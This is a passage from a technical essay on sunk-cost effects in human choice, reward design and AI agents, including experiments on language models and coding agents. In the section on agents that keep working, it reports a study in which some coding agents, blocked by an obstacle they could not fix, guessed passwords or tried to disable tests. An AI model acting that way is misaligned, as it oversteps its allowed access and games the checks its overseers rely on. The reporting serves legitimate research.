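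The earlier self therefore wants the later self to be optimistic. Convincing the later self that the chance is 80% is worth 5 to the earlier self if it is 80%, and 1 if it is actually 40%. Suppose an action costs the earlier self 0.5 if the chance is 80% and 1 if it is 40%, and that she doesn't act when indifferent. She then takes the action only if the chance is 80%, so the later self can trust a trace of it as evidence of good chances. The later self completes the project with probability 0.4 if she sees the trace and 0.2 if she doesn't. The old expense changes her decision although it affects neither the prize nor the cost of completion.

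Hong and Zhao find that without present bias, nobody would take a substantial costly action, because the two selves want the same thing and the earlier one could just tell the later one her chances. They also find that when her chances can take a whole range of values and present bias is severe enough, a larger sunk cost makes completion more likely. *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device*, the published version by Hong, Huang and Zhao, adds a laboratory experiment whose results are consistent with the theory.

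A commitment would work better in the example. The figures below show what the project is worth to the earlier self when her chance of success is 80%.

| Arrangement | Value to the earlier self |
|---|---|
| Later self thinks the chance is 40% | 7 |
| Costly action that reveals the chance | 11.5 |
| Written record of the chance | 12 |
| Binding promise to pay up to 80 | 16 |

The costly action can achieve no more than a truthful note, and it reduces the payoff by 0.5. The promise brings the largest gain because, unlike the other two, it overcomes the later self's impatience. However, the promise needs the right limit. A promise to complete the project regardless of cost would be worth 15 to someone with an 80% chance, but −5 to someone with a 40% chance, who would get 3 without any promise.

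People don't always have such a promise available, or want one. Hyndman and Bisin (2021) ask who would choose an outside commitment, and distinguish present-biased people who know about their bias from those who don't. Someone who expects to be patient tomorrow sees no need for one. A concern for sunk costs, however, works without any foresight. The experiment in *Sunk Cost Bias and Time Inconsistency* found that sunk costs can make people better off by getting them to work harder.

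But this benefit depends on the direction of the other bias. Hong and Zhao mention the all-you-can-eat buffet, where people are tempted to eat too much and wanting to get their money's worth makes the temptation stronger.

An agent trained with a constant discount factor γ has no present bias, so this argument for the term rarely applies to it. It may still be too short-sighted because the designer set γ too low. A project that gives a reward of −5 now and 10 in ten periods is worth about −1.5 at γ = 0.9 and 4.0 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ would get the agent to take on the project, but a quit charge wouldn't, because K is zero when the agent decides whether to start. If the agent instead helps people who have present bias, it can offer them a deadline or a promise that they choose for themselves.

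### Valuing the past for its own sake

So far the designer has wanted the term for its effects, but some philosophers hold that past effort can matter in itself. Antti Kauppinen defends a careful version of this view in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*. He agrees that honouring a genuine sunk cost is irrational. If you have paid $120 for a concert and then receive a free ticket to one you would enjoy more, you should go to the better concert.

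But Kauppinen doesn't think the usual theory of rational choice can explain why this is a mistake. That theory requires only coherent preferences, and it is coherent to prefer a dull evening with a used ticket to a good evening with a wasted one. The mistake must therefore be in the preference itself, which has no good reason behind it. Kauppinen proposes that a past investment is a sunk cost only if nothing you do now or later can make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. The $120 meets this condition, but he argues that some other investments don't.

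Kauppinen's argument relies on the claim that later events can change the significance of earlier ones. For example, nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description depends on what followed. He also claims that part of what is good for a person is to pursue worthwhile aims well over time. On his view, an action is better for you if it contributes to reaching your aims, including aims you adopt later, and success or failure matters more the more effort and skill you have put in. If both claims are right, what you do now can make your past better or worse for you.

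One of Kauppinen's examples is Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction and must choose between two equally worthy jobs, one of which involves helping young people who misuse drugs and alcohol. Kauppinen stipulates that Jerry would be equally successful and happy in either job and would not dwell on his past. It still seems reasonable for Jerry to prefer the job that makes use of his years of addiction.

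The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that we should care about the past, even though it is over, because we expect our future selves to carry on our present projects and so owe the same to our past selves. Kauppinen thinks this treats one person as several. It is unclear why prudence would require me to do anything for a past self who is a different person, and if she is me, her good is part of my own, so my caring about it needs no special explanation.

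If Kauppinen is right about a particular case, the reward premise fails there, as it did for the violinist whose past practice makes playing more enjoyable. Past effort affects the value of future outcomes in such a case, so it belongs in r(s, a). The equation for W is then correct, and it would be a mistake to call its solution biased or to measure its losses against V.

A designer who accepts this still has reason to reject λK. Money is a poor measure of what Kauppinen values, since buying a ticket hardly counts as pursuing an aim. He also doesn't favour the current project as such. Jerry's earlier project was getting drunk, and he redeems it by doing something else. A quit charge penalises an agent that drops a failed design and uses the lessons in a new one, even though on Kauppinen's view this redeems the old work.

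### Justifying a past choice

A psychological theory leads to a similar conclusion. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, propose that people want their past choices to look right. After making a first choice and learning how things stand, a person picks a second action together with a *rationale*, which is a set of preferences that she could plausibly claim to have. She maximises

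(1 − ρ) · u + ρ · [ v − v_max ]

Here u is the value of both her choices by her real preferences, and v is their value by the rationale. The term v_max is the highest value she could have achieved by that rationale, knowing what she knows now. The bracket measures her regret, which is zero if her choices were the best possible by the rationale. The weight ρ is how much she cares about that regret.

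In their example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game that he values at $180, and a snowstorm makes the drive as unpleasant as losing $200. He ends up at −$100 if he stays home and −$120 if he goes. But if he goes, he can tell himself that he loves basketball enough to value the game at $300 or more, which would mean that buying the ticket was no mistake. He goes if ρ is above 1/6.

The theory predicts that Bob stays at home if the ticket was free and he lost $100 on an unexpectedly high utility bill, because he made no choice that needs defending. It also predicts that he lets a $100 financial option expire if exercising it in a snowstorm would lose him another $20, because no plausible rationale involves preferring less money. In both these cases and the original one, K is 100 and the better action is worth 20 more, so a quit charge with λ above 0.2 would lead to the wrong action.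 To reproduce Bob's behaviour, a designer would need to record what he chose and what his alternatives were.

Eyster and colleagues' theory describes how people behave, but doesn't settle whether relief from regret should count as part of a person's good. If it should, Bob is again solving the right problem, and the designer hasn't misspecified anything.

Even then, the anticipation distortion remains. Suppose that ρ is 0.15, so Bob would sensibly stay at home in the snow rather than drive to justify his purchase, and that the chance of snow is 42%. The ticket is worth 0.58 × 80 − 0.42 × 100 = 4.4 by his real preferences, so he should buy it. If he also counts his future regret, good weather brings him only 0.85 × 80 = 68 and snow still brings −100, so the ticket is worth about −2.6 and he doesn't buy it. Eyster and colleagues call someone who plans this way an "empathetic sophisticate",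 which is an anticipating planner in the terms used here.

Kauppinen's view has the same consequence. Suppose that each unit of effort adds μ to the value of success and takes μ from the value of failure. With effort E and a chance of success p, this changes the value of a project by

μE(2p − 1)

A project that takes one unit of effort and has a 30% chance of returning 4 is worth 0.2 by itself. At μ = 1, the effort at stake lowers this to −0.2, and the agent declines. If success is likely and μ is large, the agent may instead have an incentive to make its work harder than necessary. Kauppinen accepts a mild form of this, saying that a demanding route to the same goal can be in our interest, though it usually means giving up too many other opportunities. A designer could remove the reward for needless work by counting only effort that contributed to the result, but the agent would still avoid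 risky projects because its effort might be wasted.

If past effort has value in itself, a good planner should foresee that value, and it is correct to turn down some risky but otherwise worthwhile projects. A designer who believes past effort has this value but thinks turning down those projects is wrong can make the agent plan as if its stock of past effort were fixed. The agent then ignores the value of past effort when it decides which projects to start.

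## Testing trained policies for sunk-cost effects

We can't tell from a trained network's weights which Bellman equation it solves, but we can observe what it chooses. To test for a sunk-cost effect, we put the agent in the same situation twice, with a different past investment K each time, and compare how often it continues:

D = P(continue | s, high K) − P(continue | s, low K)

If the agent solves the base problem, D is zero unless quitting and continuing are equally good.

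A D of zero does not rule out a sunk-cost effect, because a quit charge of λK changes a choice only when it outweighs the base advantage of quitting. If quitting is better by 5 before the charge, an agent with λ = 0.5 quits at both K = 2 and K = 8, so D is zero. A more sensitive test offers the agent a reward for quitting and finds the smallest one it accepts. This smallest reward is the same at every K for an unbiased agent, but for a present-only planner with a quit charge it rises by λ with each extra unit invested.

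### What else changes with K

K usually rises with progress, so an agent that continues only because little work remains can appear to honour sunk costs. The tester therefore has to vary K while holding the remaining work fixed.

Even then, the agent may be able to infer something about its chances from a large K. As shown earlier, two failed attempts can be a good reason to quit, and a large initial investment can be a sign of a valuable project. The tester can avoid this by setting K at random and telling the agent so. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did this when they drew the price of their counting task at random.

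The last problem is selection. In ordinary records, agents with a large K are those that didn't quit earlier, and they may have had better reasons to stay. With software, the tester can avoid this problem by copying the trained policy and setting K directly. The values of K should lie within the range covered in training, so that a network doesn't have to extrapolate.

An inherited investment helps separate the immediate distortion from the anticipation distortion. Suppose the agent starts the last decision of a project with an inherited stock K that its own spending can't change, and incurs a charge only if it quits by choice. No later charge is possible, so any effect of K on this decision comes from the immediate distortion. To isolate anticipation, the tester can start the agent at K = 0, where the immediate distortion is zero, and compare two versions of the reward, one in which spending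 adds to K and one in which it doesn't. If the agent starts the project under only one version, anticipation explains the difference.

Psychologists use inherited investments to measure the effect of responsibility instead. They compare a manager who began a failing project with one who took it over and so has no past choice of her own to justify. K is the same for both managers, so the comparison doesn't measure its effect.

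### Pigeons, rodents and people

Navarro and Fantino (2005), in *The Sunk Cost Effect in Pigeons and Humans*, trained pigeons to peck a key for food. Food came after 10 pecks on half of the trials, after 40 on a quarter, after 80 on an eighth and after 160 on an eighth. A second key let the bird abandon the trial and start a new one. After 10 pecks without food, a bird that stayed needed another 70 on average. A bird that always gave up at that point would need only about 20 pecks per meal.

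The pigeons tended to keep pecking when nothing marked the change in their prospects, and to leave when the key changed colour after the tenth peck. They had made the same 10 pecks in both conditions, so K can't explain the difference in behaviour. It seems more likely that they had trouble noticing that their prospects had worsened. The pigeons over-persisted, but the comparison doesn't show that this depended on K.

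Sweis, Abram and colleagues (2018) came closer to a matched test in *Sensitivity to "Sunk Costs" in Mice, Rats, and Humans*. Mice and rats ran a maze with four feeding sites, where the pitch of a tone indicated how long they had to wait for food. An animal could skip the offer or enter a waiting zone, where the tone counted down and the animal could still leave. People did a similar task in which they waited for short videos. The researchers compared individuals who had the same time left to wait but had already waited different lengths of time. In all three species, those who had waited longer were more likely to stay to the end. Time spent deciding whether to accept the offer had no such effect.

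Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022) argue in *Apparent Sunk Cost Effect in Rational Agents* that selection can produce the same pattern. An animal's interest in the food varies from visit to visit, and it is more likely to leave when its interest is low, so long visits are mostly ones when it wanted the food. Their simulated agent maximises reward without taking past waiting into account, but it still appears to respond to the time it has waited.

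An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an animal is keen on half of its visits and lukewarm on the other half. In every five seconds of waiting, it has a 10% chance of leaving if it is keen and a 50% chance if it is lukewarm, however long it has already waited.

- On visits with a 10-second wait, it stays to the end with probability ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.25, or 53%.
- On visits with a 20-second wait, consider only those on which it is still there after 10 seconds. It also has 10 seconds left on these visits, but 76% of them are now keen ones. It stays to the end on 68% of them.

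The difference is 15 percentage points, although past waiting never affects the animal's choice. The results of Sweis and colleagues are therefore compatible with a sunk-cost effect but don't establish one. Ott and colleagues propose a revised task that would distinguish between the two explanations. Another remedy would be to close the exit for a random time at the start of each wait, so no animal could leave before the comparison begins.

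### Language models asked to choose

With a language model, a tester can change only one sentence of a prompt. Bose (2026) did this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model decided whether to continue a business project, and the prompt either did or didn't mention an earlier investment. The experiment's 12 conditions, with 160 trials each, varied whether the prompt named the psychological effect, whether the scenario was a textbook one or an invented one, and whether the model was told to be agreeable, told to be disagreeable, or given neither instruction.

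Mentioning the investment made no difference in nine conditions and changed the rate of continuing by at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three. The corresponding effect in people is about 35 points. Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

This experiment is the language-model study closest to the matched test, but its prompts say that the project has poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. If the model nearly always quits when given this information, the experiment can't detect a small sunk-cost effect. It rules out an effect strong enough to overcome a clear statement that quitting is better, which is roughly what the human figure measures.

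Naming the effect made no difference either, though it did in another of Bose's tests. In a task based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, the same model never followed a wrong majority when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. The model may have been reproducing a result from its training data. People who write about sunk costs usually advise ignoring them, which might explain why naming that effect had no influence, but the experiment doesn't test this.

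Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, seem to disagree. They ran 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini to test for *escalation of commitment*, the usual name in management research for putting more resources into a failing course of action. They found little escalation in some settings and a great deal in others. However, the four studies were designed to answer different questions, and none varies K.

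The first study follows a classic experiment with human subjects. The model gave $10 million to one of two divisions of a company, or learned that a predecessor had done so. It then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. After bad results, it gave the original division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first choice itself and $5.18 million if its predecessor had. People in the original experiment did the opposite, investing most when they were responsible for a bad choice. The prompt for the model's own choice also warned that its job depended on sound judgment, so the small difference may not come from responsibility alone. The earlier investment was always $10 million, so the study didn't test whether a larger one would change the result.

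In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. After bad results, it never supported his plan to reinvest in the same division (0 of 500 trials). The paper's overall rate of support for escalation, 26%, is harder to interpret because it also counts trials where the model endorsed a plan to switch divisions.

In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages after a bad result. They escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when one was the decision-maker and the other an adviser, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when they decided as equals. The difference shows that how the model discusses a decision can matter, but it doesn't measure the effect of past investment, which was the same in both groups. The paper also reports inconsistent averages for the share given to one division, with 0.462 and 0.992 for the two groups but 0.487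 for all trials, which should be about 0.73.

The last study placed the model under several pressures at once. The model played a finance executive who had championed one division for over two decades and now had to divide $50 million between that division, which was declining, and a stronger one. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay, and held stock options tied to the declining division. The model gave the declining division 68.95% of the money on average, and at least 60% in nearly every trial.

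Barkett and colleagues compare this with an even split, since the study has no condition without the past commitment. An even split is a poor benchmark for an executive whose stock options depend on the division, because he may gain personally from supporting it. The options are a future payoff, so they violate the reward premise. The prompt also asked the model to respond as a leader confronting sunk costs. The result shows that a detailed role can lead o4-mini to make a poor investment for the company, but not how much of that is due to past spending.

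The two papers are therefore compatible. Bose removed the past investment from the prompt, and one model's choices hardly changed. Barkett and colleagues kept the past investment but changed who made the decision and under what pressure, and a different model's choices changed a lot.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on 30 kinds of judgment bias, including the sunk-cost effect. For each bias they used 100 pairs of prompts, one prompt with a trigger for the bias and one without, and the model answered on a scale from 0% to 100%. The trigger lowered the answer by an average of 4.3 points in GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 in Llama and 2.7 in Qwen. These averages cover all 30 biases, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, so they are weak evidence about sunk costs in particular. Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by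 Malberg and others, who wrote the test items, that language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. That conflicts with Bose's result, possibly because the models differed or because the prompts differed in how clearly they favoured quitting.

In the two open models, Huang and colleagues also found directions in the networks' internal activity that distinguished prompts encouraging a mental shortcut from prompts warning against it. Pushing the activity along these directions reduced biased answers by 26–32%. But in their robustness tests, random directions reduced biased answers by about as much, with no significant difference for any family of biases in either model. The intervention is therefore weak evidence that the researchers had located the judgment biases, and it can't identify a separate representation of past investment.

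### Agents that keep working

An agent that uses tools makes many decisions in a row, using up time and compute as it goes. Such agents often persist too long, but it is hard to tell whether their past effort is the reason.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents software bugs to fix and then broke something that the agents couldn't repair themselves. In one case, the source files were read-only and only an administrator could change that. The tests covered eight model configurations: Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, two sizes of Qwen3-Coder, two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) and two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro). Each agent had up to 80 steps. For each kind of obstacle, the researchers defined in advance what an agent had to see to have enough evidence that it needed outside help.

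When the obstacle was permanent, agents had enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs went on until the agent reached a limit. Some agents guessed passwords or tried to disable tests, and every unsafe request detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

In half of the runs, the researchers gave agents a tool for asking a human for help, with instructions on when to use it. These agents had enough evidence after almost the same number of steps as agents without the tool, but they then made only 17.5 further calls, and 6.7% of their runs reached the limit. Much of the agents' persistence therefore seems to have depended on how they evaluated the option of stopping. A sunk-cost effect could still account for some of the rest, because the experiment never varied K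 at a fixed point.

Two of the obstacles come close to varying past effort alone. In one, the agent loses access to its working environment early on, and in the other, it loses access only after it has edited the code. But an agent that has edited the code may have a useful patch to save, so its prospects differ too.

Chen and colleagues suggest that agents persist because their training rewards them for completing tasks. The Bellman equation shows how this could happen without a sunk-cost term. Suppose an agent receives 1 for a working fix and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for each step. Quitting is worth 0 and continuing can't be worth less, so the agent has no reason to stop while it has any chance of success. If the designer cares about wasted time, the reward omits a penalty for it. A test that varied only past investment, K, would find no effect.

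In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose search tool had stopped returning anything useful. The agents had a budget of eight actions to answer questions that required two facts. The seven agents used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to search.

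Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgments, the agents called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point, although it got 114 of them right when the researchers forced it to answer.

To find out what stopping depended on, Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step: those that had judged every result useless, and those that had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. If agents stop because useless results have accumulated, the first group should answer more often. In the four ordinary open models, run without extra instructions, that group answered 2 to 11 percentage points less often. This may be partly sensible, since an agent that has found something useful is better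 able to answer. A further analysis separated the effect of having found something useful from the effect of accumulated useless results. It still found that each additional useless result slightly reduced the chance of stopping in the three smaller models.

The study compares agents at the same step, so their past effort is roughly constant while the evidence varies. A sunk-cost test would instead vary the number of calls already made, with the evidence and the remaining budget held constant. The study therefore shows over-persistence but not dependence on K.

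Other conditions point to a different cause, the deadline. When the prompt stated the budget, the three smaller models usually waited until their last action to answer. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The models had made the same number of calls by the eighth action under either budget, so the deadline explains this difference.

Telling the agents that each call carried a penalty of 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, didn't stop the smaller models from waiting for the deadline. A program that forced the agent to answer once it had judged five results in a row useless worked reliably. It raised the average success rate of the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points. This rule depends on recent evidence and ignores the total number of calls, so it can be used whether or not past effort is part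 of the problem.

To turn either of these set-ups into a sunk-cost test, a researcher could give two copies of an agent the same files, the same summary of what has failed, and the same number of remaining steps. The record would show that one copy had used 10 steps so far and the other 60, with a random delay in the system given as the reason for the difference. If the second copy continued more often, that would be evidence that the agent's decision to continue depends on K.

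### Running out bad episodes in deep reinforcement learning

*The Courage to Stop*, a 2025 paper on deep reinforcement learning by Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, uses "sunk cost fallacy" in another sense, to mean running every training episode to its end even when the episode has clearly gone wrong. A simulated robot that falls over early may lie on the ground for hundreds of steps. The training program stores these steps and later learns from them, although they contain little useful information.

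Their method, LEAST (short for "learn to stop"), ends such episodes early. It uses the agent's Q-values, which estimate future return, to recognise unpromising episodes. To decide when to stop, it also uses statistics on the gradients that update the network. Liu and colleagues report that several algorithms learned more efficiently with LEAST on two standard sets of simulated control tasks, MuJoCo and the DeepMind Control Suite.

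If episodes last 1,000 steps and the robot falls at step 100 in half of them, ending those episodes at the fall reduces the average length to 550 steps. The same number of steps then provides about 1.8 times as many episodes.

Running a bad episode to the end is a different problem from adding a reward term for past investment. In ordinary training, the training program controls when an episode ends, and the agent often has no action for quitting. The program would run a bad episode to the end whether it had already lasted 10 steps or 900, and K appears nowhere in the reward. The wasted steps affect what data the agent learns from and how fast it learns. A sunk-cost term changes which policy is best, so an agent would learn the wrong behaviour even from perfect data.

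Stopping early can alter the problem if the program handles it carelessly. When an episode stops for the program's convenience, the last update should still include the estimated value of the next state:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

If the program instead records the stop as a real ending, the update uses only r. The agent then learns to expect no further reward or penalty after reaching such a state, which may be wrong.

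### An experiment still to be done

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on a reward with a deliberate sunk-cost term and then measured what the agent lost. The experiments on reward bias and step-by-step rewards described earlier are only analogous. A direct test would take few resources, and it needs a project in which agents can reach the same state after investing different amounts.

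1. The agent decides whether to start. Declining is worth 0.
2. If it starts, it pays a toll of 1 or 5, with equal probability. K is now 1 or 5.
3. It receives an offer to quit for a payment drawn evenly from between 0 and 6.
4. If it refuses, it makes one last attempt, which costs 4 and has a 50% chance of winning 12.

There is no discounting. The last attempt is worth ½ × 12 − 4 = 2 whatever the toll was, so an unbiased agent accepts any payment above 2. The project is worth 1/3 at the start, so the agent should begin.

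The earlier derivations predict what the agent would learn from each reward. In the table, λ is 0.5, and quitting for a payment counts as leaving the project unfinished.

| Reward or planner | Lowest payment accepted at K = 1 | At K = 5 | Value put on starting | Loss in base return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sunk-cost term | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Charge for voluntary quitting | 2.5 | 4.5 | −0.40 | 0.33 |
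| Same charge, applied only at the moment of choice | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Continuation bonus | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Charge on every unfinished ending | 1.25 | 2.25 | −1.22 | 0.33 |
| Charge on every ending | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | 0.33 |
| Charge on every ending, K frozen at each decision | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

Three of the rewards lead to the same choices once the agent has paid the toll, with a threshold that rises by λ for each extra unit of K. They differ in the value the agent puts on starting. An agent trained on the charge should decline the project. A present-only planner, which applies the charge only at the moment of choice, should begin because it expects to choose well later. An agent trained on the bonus should also begin, but should value the project at more than three times its true worth. The experiment therefore has to record the first decision as well as the later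 ones.

The charge on every ending shows why a matched test alone isn't enough. An agent trained with this charge accepts any payment at either K, so D is zero. But its threshold is 2 too low, because its policy accounts for the 0.5 × 4 that the last attempt would add to the charge. To confirm this cause, the researcher could fix K at 1 or 5 so that the last attempt doesn't add to it. The threshold should then return to 2.

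An agent that learns to decline the project gets no further practice at the later choices, so some training episodes should begin just after the toll. After training, the researcher would turn learning off and present every combination of K and payment directly, which avoids the selection problem in the rodent study. The analysis should treat each separately trained agent as one observation, because thousands of choices by a single network may all reflect the same chance variation in training.

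One group of agents should see K but train without the reward term for past investment. Any effect of K in that group would come from imperfect learning and would show how much variation to expect by chance. The researcher should first test agents that store their values in a table, where the predictions are exact apart from sampling error, and then test neural networks. If the tabular agents match the predictions and the networks don't, the likely cause is approximation error in the networks rather than a mistake in the derivation.

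We can use the same project to test fading. Suppose the agent must wait five periods between the toll and the offer, waiting is free, and the retention rate is δ = 0.9. A toll of 5 then counts as 2.95 when the offer arrives, so under the charge for voluntary quitting, the lowest acceptable payment should fall from 4.5 to about 3.5.

A written version would suit language models. The prompt would state the cost of the final attempt, its chance of success, the prize and the payment for quitting, and add that a lottery had set the earlier toll. With payments close to 2, neither option would be obviously better, whereas one was in Bose's prompts. Researchers could test existing models and then copies trained with a reward for past investment. They could also give the trained copies unfamiliar projects, to see whether that reward in one task makes a model honour sunk costs in others. Researchers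 can't predict this from the Bellman equation, because it describes the best policy for the task with the reward, not how a network generalises to other tasks.
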